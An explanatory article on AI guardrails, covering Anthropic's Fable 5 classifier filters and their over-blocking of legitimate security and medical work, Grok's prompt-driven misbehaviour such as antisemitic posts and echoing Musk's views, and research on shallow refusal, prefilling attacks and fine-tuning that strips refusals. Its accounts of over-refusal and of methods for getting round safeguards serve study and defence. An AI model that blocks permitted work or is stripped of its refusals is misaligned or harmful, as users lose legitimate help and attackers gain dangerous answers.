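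Computer security results were unaffected in that test, yet security professionals complained loudly. One practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US found that legitimate prompts triggered fallbacks significantly more often than Anthropic's 5% suggested. Terms central to defensive work, such as CVEs, the standard reference numbers for known vulnerabilities, were enough to trigger them. The practitioner took the 5% for a false-positive rate, but it is the share of sessions with any fallback, justified or not. The French site Developpez.com reports similar frustration in *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, where researchers describe filters that react to keywords during simple code analysis. Anthropic's filters are trained classifiers, but a wide safety margin can make a classifier behave much like a word list, because defenders and attackers use the same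 terms. The professionals' experience may have differed so much from the test results because the exam questions tested knowledge about security, whereas the professionals were asking the model to do security work.

A block can also disrupt a user's work more than a weaker answer would. In the exam test, which used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, a block produced an error message and no answer. The testers warn that when several AI agents work together, one such error can halt the whole job. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes users whose sessions stopped partway through a task, and repeats a joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

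The filters also prevented several independent organisations from fully evaluating Fable 5, because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. The filters they encountered covered AI development work as well as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

### Narrowing the filters

Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the constitution of its biology classifier to describe permitted uses in much more detail, consulting internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic reported that the update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Users can now expect far fewer interruptions when they ask about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology, and healthcare professionals can get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology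 and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

Anthropic has described the 85% fall in two ways. In August the company applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks, but *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second claim is narrower and could be true even if biology fallbacks fell by less than 85% overall, since requests about research still trigger the filter.

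Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of the expected reduction comes from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It is not allowed to search compiled programs, the form users usually receive, because attackers are more likely to have only that version. It is also not allowed to write exploits.

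The classifier also seems to have become more precise. For the Fable 5.1 *System Card* (2026), Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic attributes the difference from Opus 5 to a wider safety margin, which it chose because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

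Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, gives a rough measure of how much Fable's remaining filters lower performance. Mythos scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Fable scored 55.8%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the developer paddo (2026), attributes the gap of 5.1 percentage points to cybersecurity filters that interrupt tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. That is a reasonable first estimate, since Opus 4.8 took over the flagged tasks, but chance variation between runs could account for some of the gap.

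Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing across three of Anthropic's products. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Two successive cuts of 60% would leave cybersecurity blocks about 84% below their level under Fable 5, but this estimate is rough because the first cut is an average per session in Claude Code and the second also covers other products. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research.

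### Do the narrower filters miss more?

None of these percentages shows whether more harmful requests now get through. False positives are easy to find because users see them and complain, but someone who gets forbidden help has no reason to report it. At the rate of harmful exchanges in the million-exchange example, a filter that caught 90% of them instead of 95% would miss one more in every two million exchanges. Nobody would notice that in ordinary traffic, so detecting it requires deliberate tests.

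For the August biology update, Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate. The classifier could plausibly have improved on both counts, because more detailed rules can help it distinguish requests it should catch from those it should allow. Without a miss rate, outsiders cannot tell how much of the 85% improvement came without missing more of the requests it should catch.

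The evidence for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter is better. When Anthropic tested the filter on known harmful examples, the share it flagged reached the top of the scale. The company also had another language model attack Fable 5.1 automatically, making up to 400 calls per task and going back to try a different approach whenever the filter blocked it. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5.

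These results suggest that the narrower filter did not make Fable 5.1 much easier to misuse. But Anthropic ran both tests itself, and a test cannot reveal small differences when the filter scores at the top of the scale. The tests also measure the filter against the new policy, so anyone who thinks help with finding vulnerabilities in source code is dangerous would count some of the newly permitted requests as misses. For Fable 5.2, Pogorelec reports the company's assurance that the safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, but that is not a test result.

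A fairer way to compare filters is to set them all to the same refusal rate and count what each one misses. Cunningham and colleagues did this for several versions of the Constitutional Classifiers, setting each to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. On real traffic, their final design refused 0.050% of requests, compared with 0.073% for the rebuilt older pair. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in the final design in about 198,000 attempts. They found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older pair, a rate equivalent to about four in 198,000. This is the clearest published sign that a filter can reduce both kinds of error, but one weakness is too few to measure the improvement precisely. The research also concerned weapons of mass destruction, not cybersecurity.

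### How much caution is justified?

Anthropic defends its caution first by citing its own tests, which indicated that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find elsewhere. Legitimate work can also involve the same steps as an attack. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic adds that waiting for a more precise filter, instead of releasing the model with a crude one, would have delayed access by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

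In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic was never going to offer Mythos to the public, so users whom the filter sends to Opus 5% of the time should compare that with using Opus all the time. Mowshowitz accepts that avoiding misses takes priority, but still wants Anthropic to cut the 5% to 1% and then 0.1%.

This comparison is convincing for a typical user, but much less so for a biologist or a security engineer, whose work questions may go to Opus most of the time. They gain little from the new model, and if it stops partway through a task, they may be better off using Opus from the start.

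Security researchers object that the filter withholds the model from people who would use it to protect others. Anthropic partly agrees. It cites the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers find and responsibly disclose vulnerabilities, and with Fable 5.1 it began allowing users to search for them in source code. Clinicians also had a strong case. One of the medical questions blocked in the exam test was about how long the body takes to replenish phosphocreatine, an energy store in muscle, after intense exercise. The answer is in textbooks and doesn't help anyone make a weapon, so blocking the question protected nobody directly. The only justification was that the classifier could not yet reliably separate such questions from dangerous ones, and Anthropic largely removed that justification within two months.

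Better classifiers cannot tell a legitimate researcher from an attacker when both would type the same words. For these cases, Anthropic vets applicants through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, and gives those it approves looser safeguards. When Fable 5.1 came out, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic has since expanded both programmes. Researchers who have not passed the vetting still face the full filter.

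## Who can change the guardrails after release?

Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's filters in the summer of 2026 without retraining the model itself. A model's trained refusals are stored in its parameters, so changing them requires more training. Most other guardrails are text or settings in ordinary software, and anyone with the right access can change some of them in minutes.

| Guardrail | What changes | Who can change it |
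|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The written instructions | The provider in its own apps, the operator in its own product |
| Filter threshold | One number | Whoever runs the filter |
| Written policy | The rules on allowed and forbidden content | Whoever runs the filter |
| Fallback | The model that answers flagged requests | The provider in its own apps, often the operator elsewhere |
| Access tier | Which filters apply to which customers | The provider |

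A new filter threshold can take effect with the next message, and so can a new policy if the filter reads the policy each time it runs. A classifier trained on examples generated from the policy needs retraining first, as Anthropic's biology filter did in August, but the chatbot itself stays the same.

Anthropic can also change the fallback model. At launch, Fable 5 handed flagged requests to Opus 4.8, then the newest Opus model. Pogorelec reports that by November, Fable 5.2 was sending flagged biology requests to Opus 5 but still sending flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, although Opus 5.5 was already out. Anthropic may have kept Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity because an older model limits how much help a flagged user can get.

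### What a system prompt can repair

In the system card for Fable 5, a document on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic reports how the model handled conversations of several messages about suicide and self-harm. It responded appropriately in 58% of them without a system prompt, and in 96% with the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's own app. The margins of error were 14 and 6 percentage points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

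Anthropic had rewritten that prompt before release to correct faults its reviewers found. The new text made Fable 5 less likely to introduce a diagnosis the user had not mentioned or to suggest substitutes for self-harm (suggesting them is clinically contested). It did less to stop the model from endorsing self-harm as an effective way to cope, and Anthropic is considering further training to address this.

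The same system prompt does not help every model equally. In conversations testing child safety, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, responded appropriately 92% of the time without a system prompt and 85% of the time on claude.ai, which uses one.

Prompts can also correct outdated information. Fable 5 may still direct people with eating disorders to a helpline that has closed, so the claude.ai prompt lists a working one. Drew Breunig found many such corrections in an earlier Claude prompt of about 17,000 words, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. One was that Donald Trump was president, included because the model's knowledge ended in October 2024.

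### Grok's changing instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It answers users publicly on X, Musk's social network, so many people notice when its behaviour changes.

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the change and blamed an xAI employee who had come from OpenAI, saying the employee had made it without asking anyone for confirmation. He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

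The instruction and its removal are well documented, but the account of who was responsible comes only from xAI. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) adds that xAI's reviewers reportedly missed the change before a larger update, which suggests that both the employee and the review process were at fault. Babuschkin cited the visible prompt as evidence of openness. The prompt also contained an instruction never to display its text, which he described as a precaution against Grok including it in answers by accident.

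That same week, Grok had told users that Trump deserved the death penalty. xAI quickly suppressed the answer by adding a prompt instruction not to comment on such questions, before it knew why the model gave that answer. It promised a permanent fix once it had found the cause.

Another change was visible only in Grok's answers. By April 2025, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X. The Decoder tested two versions of Grok with rephrased and follow-up questions, got the same cautious reply, and inferred that xAI had intervened deliberately. That is plausible, but consistent answers cannot show whether xAI changed the prompt, the model or the sources that Grok searched.

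For several hours on 14 May, Grok inserted discussions of "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, including a baseball player's salary. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated company policy.

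xAI did not name the person who made the change. Platformer notes that Musk often shares claims about violence against white South Africans, but this does not show that he ordered the change. One researcher obtained the purported altered text from Grok, but this is poor evidence because chatbots can make up such text. xAI admitted that someone had circumvented its code review. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor answers around the clock.

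In July, days after Musk announced an upgrade, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The Irish Times' *How Elon Musk’s rogue Grok chatbot became a cautionary AI tale* reports that, shortly before the posts began, somebody had added a line to xAI's code repository telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI later removed it. The timing suggests that the line may have caused the posts, but the cause was still unclear when the newspaper published its account. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI said it had acted to stop hate speech before Grok posts it, which implies some kind of output filter.

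xAI gave a more specific account of two faults in Grok 4, the version it released that month. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the internet and found a viral joke about "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought, it looked up the views of Musk or xAI and aligned its answer with them. The software developer Simon Willison traced the repairs in xAI's published files. Willison (2025) quotes new instructions telling Grok to reason independently of Musk's stated beliefs and to distrust outside sources about its own identity. These instructions addressed the two faults directly, though xAI's statement gave no test results to show how well they worked.

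In the next scandal, users got Grok to digitally undress adults and, in some cases, children in photographs. In January 2026, xAI restricted image generation through Grok on X to paying subscribers. Gold reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* that outside researchers then noticed further changes. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, found that Grok was refusing more requests, even from subscribers, and sometimes described a scene or produced a tamer image instead. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, saw fewer bikini images but found that Grok responded differently to pornographic requests on X than on its own website.

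xAI did not respond to CNN's request for comment on these changes. Musk denied knowing of any naked images of minors and insisted that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. The researchers replied that the main problem was images of minors in revealing clothing or sexual poses, and that fully nude images were rare. The subscriber restriction was an identifiable change of access, but the other new limits were inferences from Grok's behaviour. From outside, nobody could tell whether xAI had rewritten a prompt, tightened a filter or done both.

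### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with one limit that users could not see. It applied to work on frontier language models (the most capable of their time), including designing AI chips and systems that spread training over many computers. According to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Fable 5 would still answer when a safeguard detected such a request, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answer less useful.

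According to the card, Anthropic could do this by changing the prompt or by using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of parameters instead of the whole model. It could also use steering vectors, which shift the model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. Anthropic had publicly demonstrated a similar technique in 2024 by amplifying the activations linked to the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend $10, that version of Claude recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

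Anthropic expected the hidden limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. In the revised system card, the company says it worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards.

Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes several of them. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled that Anthropic would withdraw access secretly. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

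The secrecy also meant that a user who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model was bad at the task or the safeguard had interfered. Researchers comparing models might publish misleading results, and people whose requests triggered the safeguard by mistake would have no reason to report it.

By the day after the launch, Anthropic had apologised and agreed to make the limit visible. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". An attacker who sees a notice knows at once that a request has failed and can keep changing it until it succeeds. Anthropic had chosen a hidden limit because it could be narrower and ready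 sooner, with very few false positives. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers.

Probing is a real risk but a weak argument for secrecy here, because Anthropic accepted the same risk for its cybersecurity and biology filters, where a successful attack could do more immediate harm. Hiding the limit mainly saved time before the launch. Its replacement still restricts the same kind of work, so it does not satisfy every critic. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted the company to drop the restriction entirely.

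### What operators can adjust

An operator that builds a product on Fable 5 writes its own system prompt and does not inherit claude.ai's. If the operator's prompt doesn't address self-harm, users get something close to the version that responded appropriately in 58% of Anthropic's test conversations. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable protections wherever users may be in distress. A mental health service is likely to do so, but a company building a shopping assistant may never think of it.

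Operators also choose whether another model answers a request that one of Anthropic's filters has blocked. They can program the retry themselves or have Anthropic's servers automatically pass the request to a designated fallback model. The fallback is fixed in some of Anthropic's own interfaces. None of these options turns off the filter, and looser filtering requires Anthropic's approval through one of its access programmes.

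The operator has much more freedom with filters it runs itself. It can change the categories or sensitivity of a system like OpenGuardrails, rewrite the policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, or remove the filter. This lets it fit the filters to its own users, but the product's safety then depends partly on the operator's settings, which those users usually cannot see.

### One model with several sets of guardrails

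Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same parameters, so they perform similarly when Fable's filters are inactive. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of ordinary software engineering, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%.

The filters make a large difference in hacking tests. ExploitBench gives a model up to 16 points for its progress towards a working attack on each of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 points and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 steps. Flagged work normally falls back to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic considers Fable's cybersecurity performance nearly identical to that model's.

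Anthropic can also lift the safeguards for one subject and leave the rest in place. In June, it announced plans to give selected biologists a version with the cybersecurity filters but without the biology and chemistry filters. Existing users of Mythos Preview, the earlier restricted model, would get a version with the biology and chemistry filters but without the cybersecurity filters. By November, users could access the same underlying model in several ways.

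| Customer | Route in November 2026 | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Fable 5.2 | The full model for most work, with a weaker model for flagged cybersecurity and biology requests |
| Large businesses on Claude Enterprise | Claude Security, which runs Mythos 5.2 in the background | Reports of vulnerabilities in their code, with suggested patches |
| Security organisations | Application to the Cyber Verification Program | Access to Mythos, if approved |
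| Life science organisations | Application to the Life Sciences Verification Program | Access to Mythos, if approved |

Claude Security lets customers use Mythos without prompting it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest arrangement, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack. In Claude Security, the customer chooses which code to scan. For each flaw found, the customer receives a description, ratings of its severity and the model's confidence, and a proposed fix. A person must approve every patch. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in a similar way.

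The design removes the conversation in which a jailbreak would normally take place, but an attacker who scanned somebody else's code could still get a useful list of unpatched vulnerabilities. The design therefore relies on customers to scan only code they own or are authorised to test.

Vetting provides information about users that a classifier lacks, but it also gives Anthropic great influence over who can use the strongest defensive tools. The company planned the expansion of Mythos 5 in consultation with the US government, so one company and one government shaped a decision that affected defenders everywhere. An organisation they exclude cannot gain access by changing its own settings.

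### Quick changes and slow tests

Quick changes are valuable when a guardrail is doing harm. A company should be able to replace a dead helpline number or remove a political instruction without waiting for a new model. But a company that can change guardrails quickly can also release a change before it knows the side effects. In a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times, a former xAI employee described staff trying to push Grok towards a particular view without enough safety testing, probably under pressure from Musk.

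James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, recommended regression testing, in which developers run the same tests before and after a change to catch unexpected effects. Such tests can take far longer than the edit. Suppose a new prompt reduces the share of appropriate replies from 96% to 90%. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, the developers need roughly this many conversations with each version:

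n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.96 and p₂ is 0.90, so the test needs about 280 conversations before the change and 280 after it. If the margins in Anthropic's self-harm test are the usual 95% margins, that test used only about 50 conversations for each version. A test of that size can establish a jump from 58% to 96%, but it would probably miss a fall from 96% to 90%. Developers would also need to repeat the test for other subjects, since an instruction about self-harm could affect answers about medicine or crime.

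Commercial pressure can also influence changes to guardrails. According to Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests among AI models, said his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safety interventions. Anthropic had good reasons to reduce false positives, and it had told Axios in June that it planned to relax its initial caution. But blocked customers can switch to another provider, while the potential victims of a missed attack usually have no such influence. Providers therefore have a commercial reason to notice excessive blocking sooner than excessive permissiveness.

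### What publishing prompts can reveal

Published prompts make some changes easy to detect. In February 2025, users could point to the exact line about Musk and Trump, and xAI removed it. In July, Willison could follow xAI's edits to Grok 4's prompt on GitHub, where developers share code and its history, including three words added later. A change log like this lets outsiders compare a company's description of a fix with the actual text.

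Publishing the prompt does not prevent a bad change, however. The line about politically incorrect claims was in xAI's repository before the antisemitic posts began. Readers also cannot tell from a public copy whether the chatbot is running the same text. In May 2025, someone bypassed xAI's internal review to alter the live prompt, and someone with that access could presumably leave the public version untouched. Even an accurate log may omit who requested an edit and why.

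Much of a chatbot's behaviour also depends on things a prompt log would not record, such as a new filter threshold, a retrained classifier or a steering vector. Anthropic disclosed Fable 5's hidden limit in the system card, and critics found it within hours, but a user mid-conversation would have had no warning. Anthropic has since replaced the passage. The card's change log records that the safeguards changed, and the original wording can still be read in quotations such as Willison's.

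Full disclosure of guardrail changes could help attackers, especially if it included a filter's exact threshold or training examples. A provider could still publish the date and purpose of each change, with error rates before and after, without revealing those details. Where providers publish nothing, outsiders have to repeat the same requests over time and compare the answers, as researchers did with Grok's images in January 2026. This can show that a guardrail has changed, but it seldom shows which one or who ordered the change.

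## Can guardrails be trained out of the model itself?

Further training can remove most of a model's refusals, sometimes within a few steps. Refusal training changes a model's behavior far more than the information it has stored, so a model that has lost its refusals can still give dangerous answers. This is a more serious problem with open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can alter it at will and run it without filters. A provider that fine-tunes a model for a customer can inspect the training data and keep its filters running.

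### Refusal in the first few words

Because each token depends on those before it, the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful rest, given a compliant opening)

Refusal training can make this product small by reducing only the first factor. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

| | Before refusal training | After shallow training | After deeper training |
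|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant opening | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| Harmful rest, given a compliant opening | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Harmful answer overall | 85.5% | 0.95% | 0.05% |

Both trained models would look safe in an ordinary test. But if anything makes the shallow model begin its answer by complying, it completes the harmful answer 95% of the time, as it would have before training. Even without such a push, the shallow model is more than 60% likely to give at least one harmful answer in 100 independent tries at the same request, compared with about 5% for the deeper model.

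*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed that models of the time resembled the shallow case. Meta's Llama 2 chat model began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers wrote the start of a refusal for the version of Llama 2 without refusal training, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as low as 2.1%. This version could already continue a refusal, since refusals are common in ordinary text, but it didn't usually start one.

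They also measured how far refusal training had shifted the model's predictions at each position in a harmful answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(w) × ln(p(w) / q(w))

Here p(w) is the trained model's probability for the next token w, q(w) is the untrained model's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. With the invented figures and only two possible openings, the shallow model's divergence is about 2.2 at the opening and zero afterwards. In Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the real divergence was also much higher over the first few tokens than later.

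*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) gives three reasons why training settles on the opening words of a response. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the beginning. To keep the model useful, training methods penalise large departures from the original, which favours a small change. Changing the early words is also efficient because they influence everything that follows. Qi and colleagues add that a model which consistently opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening during training, so it is rarely penalised for what it would write after one.

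To fix this, they trained the model on examples in which a harmful answer begins and then breaks off into a refusal. When the researchers supplied a short harmful opening, the original Llama 2 chat model completed the answer harmfully 42.1% of the time, and the retrained model did so 2.8% of the time. Its general helpfulness score fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of the newer Llama 3 in the same way, and its rate of harmful completions fell from 81.5% to 0.6%.

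The problem is therefore treatable in small models, but Qi and colleagues found that their retrained model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. Shallow refusal also remains common, and *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) describes it as the known condition of current models. In its design, the model assesses the conversation and records a decision before it answers, and the effect of the safety training peaks around that decision instead of at the first word.

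### What a little fine-tuning does

Companies fine-tune models for ordinary reasons, such as teaching them a house style or a specialised task. In 2023, a team led by Xiangyu Qi, who also led the 2024 study, found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could undo a model's refusals at negligible cost, and that even harmless data sometimes weakened them. The 2024 study tracked this loss of refusals in Llama 2, which answered 1.5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 22.4% after two training steps and 87.9% after six.

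Shallow refusal helps explain this speed. Fine-tuning penalises a model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the text in the training example, so a lower probability means a larger penalty. For the shallow model in the table, a harmful example incurs a penalty of 4.6 at the opening, where p is 1%, but only 0.05 for the rest, where p is 95%. Fine-tuning therefore acts almost entirely on the few opening words that the refusal depends on.

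Harmless data had much less consistent effects. One harmless dataset raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, while another raised it only to 3.3%. Gemma's rate stayed below 3% with both. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also found that harmless data weakened refusals in Llama 2 and in a model from Mistral, and that mixing in harmful examples weakened them further. It treats the loss as a form of forgetting, in which new training overwrites old. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects other explanations: refusals depend on a small fraction of the parameters, the much larger original training pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour, and certain features of the new data override the refusals. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

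### When the provider does the training

Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a personalised model on them, and the customer uses the result over the internet without receiving the parameters. *Surgery* (2026) points out that this leaves the provider wholly responsible for safety, since the altered model runs on the provider's machines.

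The provider can first intervene by screening the uploaded examples. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) tested the most powerful models that major companies then let customers fine-tune, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service had moderation systems to prevent harmful fine-tuning, but Google's Vertex AI did not. The paper reports new attacks that were stronger and needed less computing power than earlier ones, and it calls resistance to fine-tuning an unsolved problem. Its account of the services dates from July 2025, and their screening may have changed since.

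Screening works best on examples that are openly harmful. *DataShield* (2026) reports that standard filters, including Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation tool, miss harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals. This is unsurprising, because those filters judge a text by its content, and these examples contain nothing forbidden. DataShield instead estimates how far each example would push the model's activations in the direction associated with compliance, and removes the worst examples before training. *Surgery* assumes, more pessimistically, that the provider cannot separate the harmful examples from the rest, and looks for a defence that does not require sorting them.

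A provider can also change how the training works. Qi and colleagues added a penalty for large shifts in the model's first few tokens. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with the penalty, compared with 88.9% without it. A harmless dataset that had raised the rate to 23.4% raised it only to 3.2% with the penalty. Performance on the customer's own task usually fell only slightly, though on one task accuracy was 37.4% with the penalty and 41.7% without it. The method protects a model only while the provider runs the training, since anyone else can omit the penalty.

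If both measures fail, the provider's filters and account monitoring remain. A customer who has trained away a model's refusals still has to get each answer past a separate output classifier, which fine-tuning the model does not change. A probe may be less reliable, because fine-tuning can alter the activations it reads. The provider would need to check that its probe still works on each customised model.

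### When the user holds the parameters

An open-weight model comes without that second line of defence, because even if its developer publishes a filter alongside it, the user decides whether to run it. The user also controls how the software generates text, so they can write the first words of an answer and have the model continue from there, which is called prefilling. This bypasses a shallow refusal without any training or clever prompting.

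*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 models from six developers with 23 kinds of prefilling. It used 179 plainly harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and counted an attack as successful only if two safety classifiers both rated the answer seriously harmful. Among six large, recent models, the best single method worked on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for four others. When every method could be tried, the success rate approached 100% for nearly all six and was 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

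The researchers also gave the models equally many tries without prefilling. Most of the six refused well, but DeepSeek-R1 answered 83% of the harmful requests at least once, so prefilling could add much less. Classifiers, not weapons specialists, scored the answers, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that such automated judges still fall short of human judgment. The results are strong evidence that the models will comply, but weaker evidence that their answers would work in practice.

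Users do not have to alter a model themselves, because others have already published altered versions. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) draws on a survey of small models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Alongside ordinary fine-tuned models, its researchers found some whose makers had trained them on harmful data or removed their refusals. The survey does not show how common such models are, because the researchers selected well-documented and varied examples. They are concerned about organisations that build on somebody else's fine-tuned model without knowing exactly how it was trained, and they propose a patch that restores refusals without further training. The patch helps a company that wants its chatbot to refuse, but someone who wants a model without refusals has no reason to install it.

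### Training that is meant to resist tampering

Developers of open-weight models want refusals, or gaps in knowledge, that last even if someone later alters the model. One method, TAR, trains the model against a simulated attacker. Another, circuit breaking, trains the model to produce very different activations from its usual ones when it processes harmful material. This disrupts its processing of that material but not of harmless text.

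Most of these methods have done badly in later tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work showing that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can consistently undo them. Independent tests of TAR also found that it made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. *TamperBench* (2026) put 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of tampering and found current defences largely unsuccessful. It also found no consistent rule for which models resist tampering best without a special defence. Llama 3 and Qwen3 showed opposite patterns when the researchers compared the original models with versions given further training.

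*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) questions the assumption, shared by TAR and a similar method, SEAM, that an attacker must fine-tune the model to make it harmful. Prefilling and directly editing the parameters to suppress refusal require no fine-tuning, but earlier work had not tested these defences against either attack. Adding another method, ART, to TAR made the model relatively more robust than the other safeguards in the study did.

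A good test result is also hard to interpret. Traditional research on attacks assumed that the attacker could inspect a model but not change it. Rando and colleagues note that someone who wants harmful information from a language model can now alter it freely and need not care whether it remains good at anything else. No list of alterations is complete, so withstanding the ones tested is weak evidence that a defence will withstand others. The research can still be useful, because a defence that makes tampering harder may deter people with little skill or money. But a developer should not rely on such a defence alone when deciding to release a dangerous model.

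### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A more durable approach is to keep dangerous material out of the original training data, so that removing the model's refusals exposes no dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats.

The filter has two stages, like the cascades that guard some chatbots. Software first searches each document for terms drawn from about 24,000 papers on relevant biology. Documents with two or more of these terms can go to a classifier, which separates the risky ones from general science. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search caught, 8.42% of the main training set. A less strict version used the classifier in the final phase of training, where it cut the share removed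 from 9.36% to 4.96%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the others on tests of general knowledge, but they did no better than chance on questions about risky biology when they had to judge each possible answer separately. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best existing defences withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge, because the models had learned little of it in the first place.

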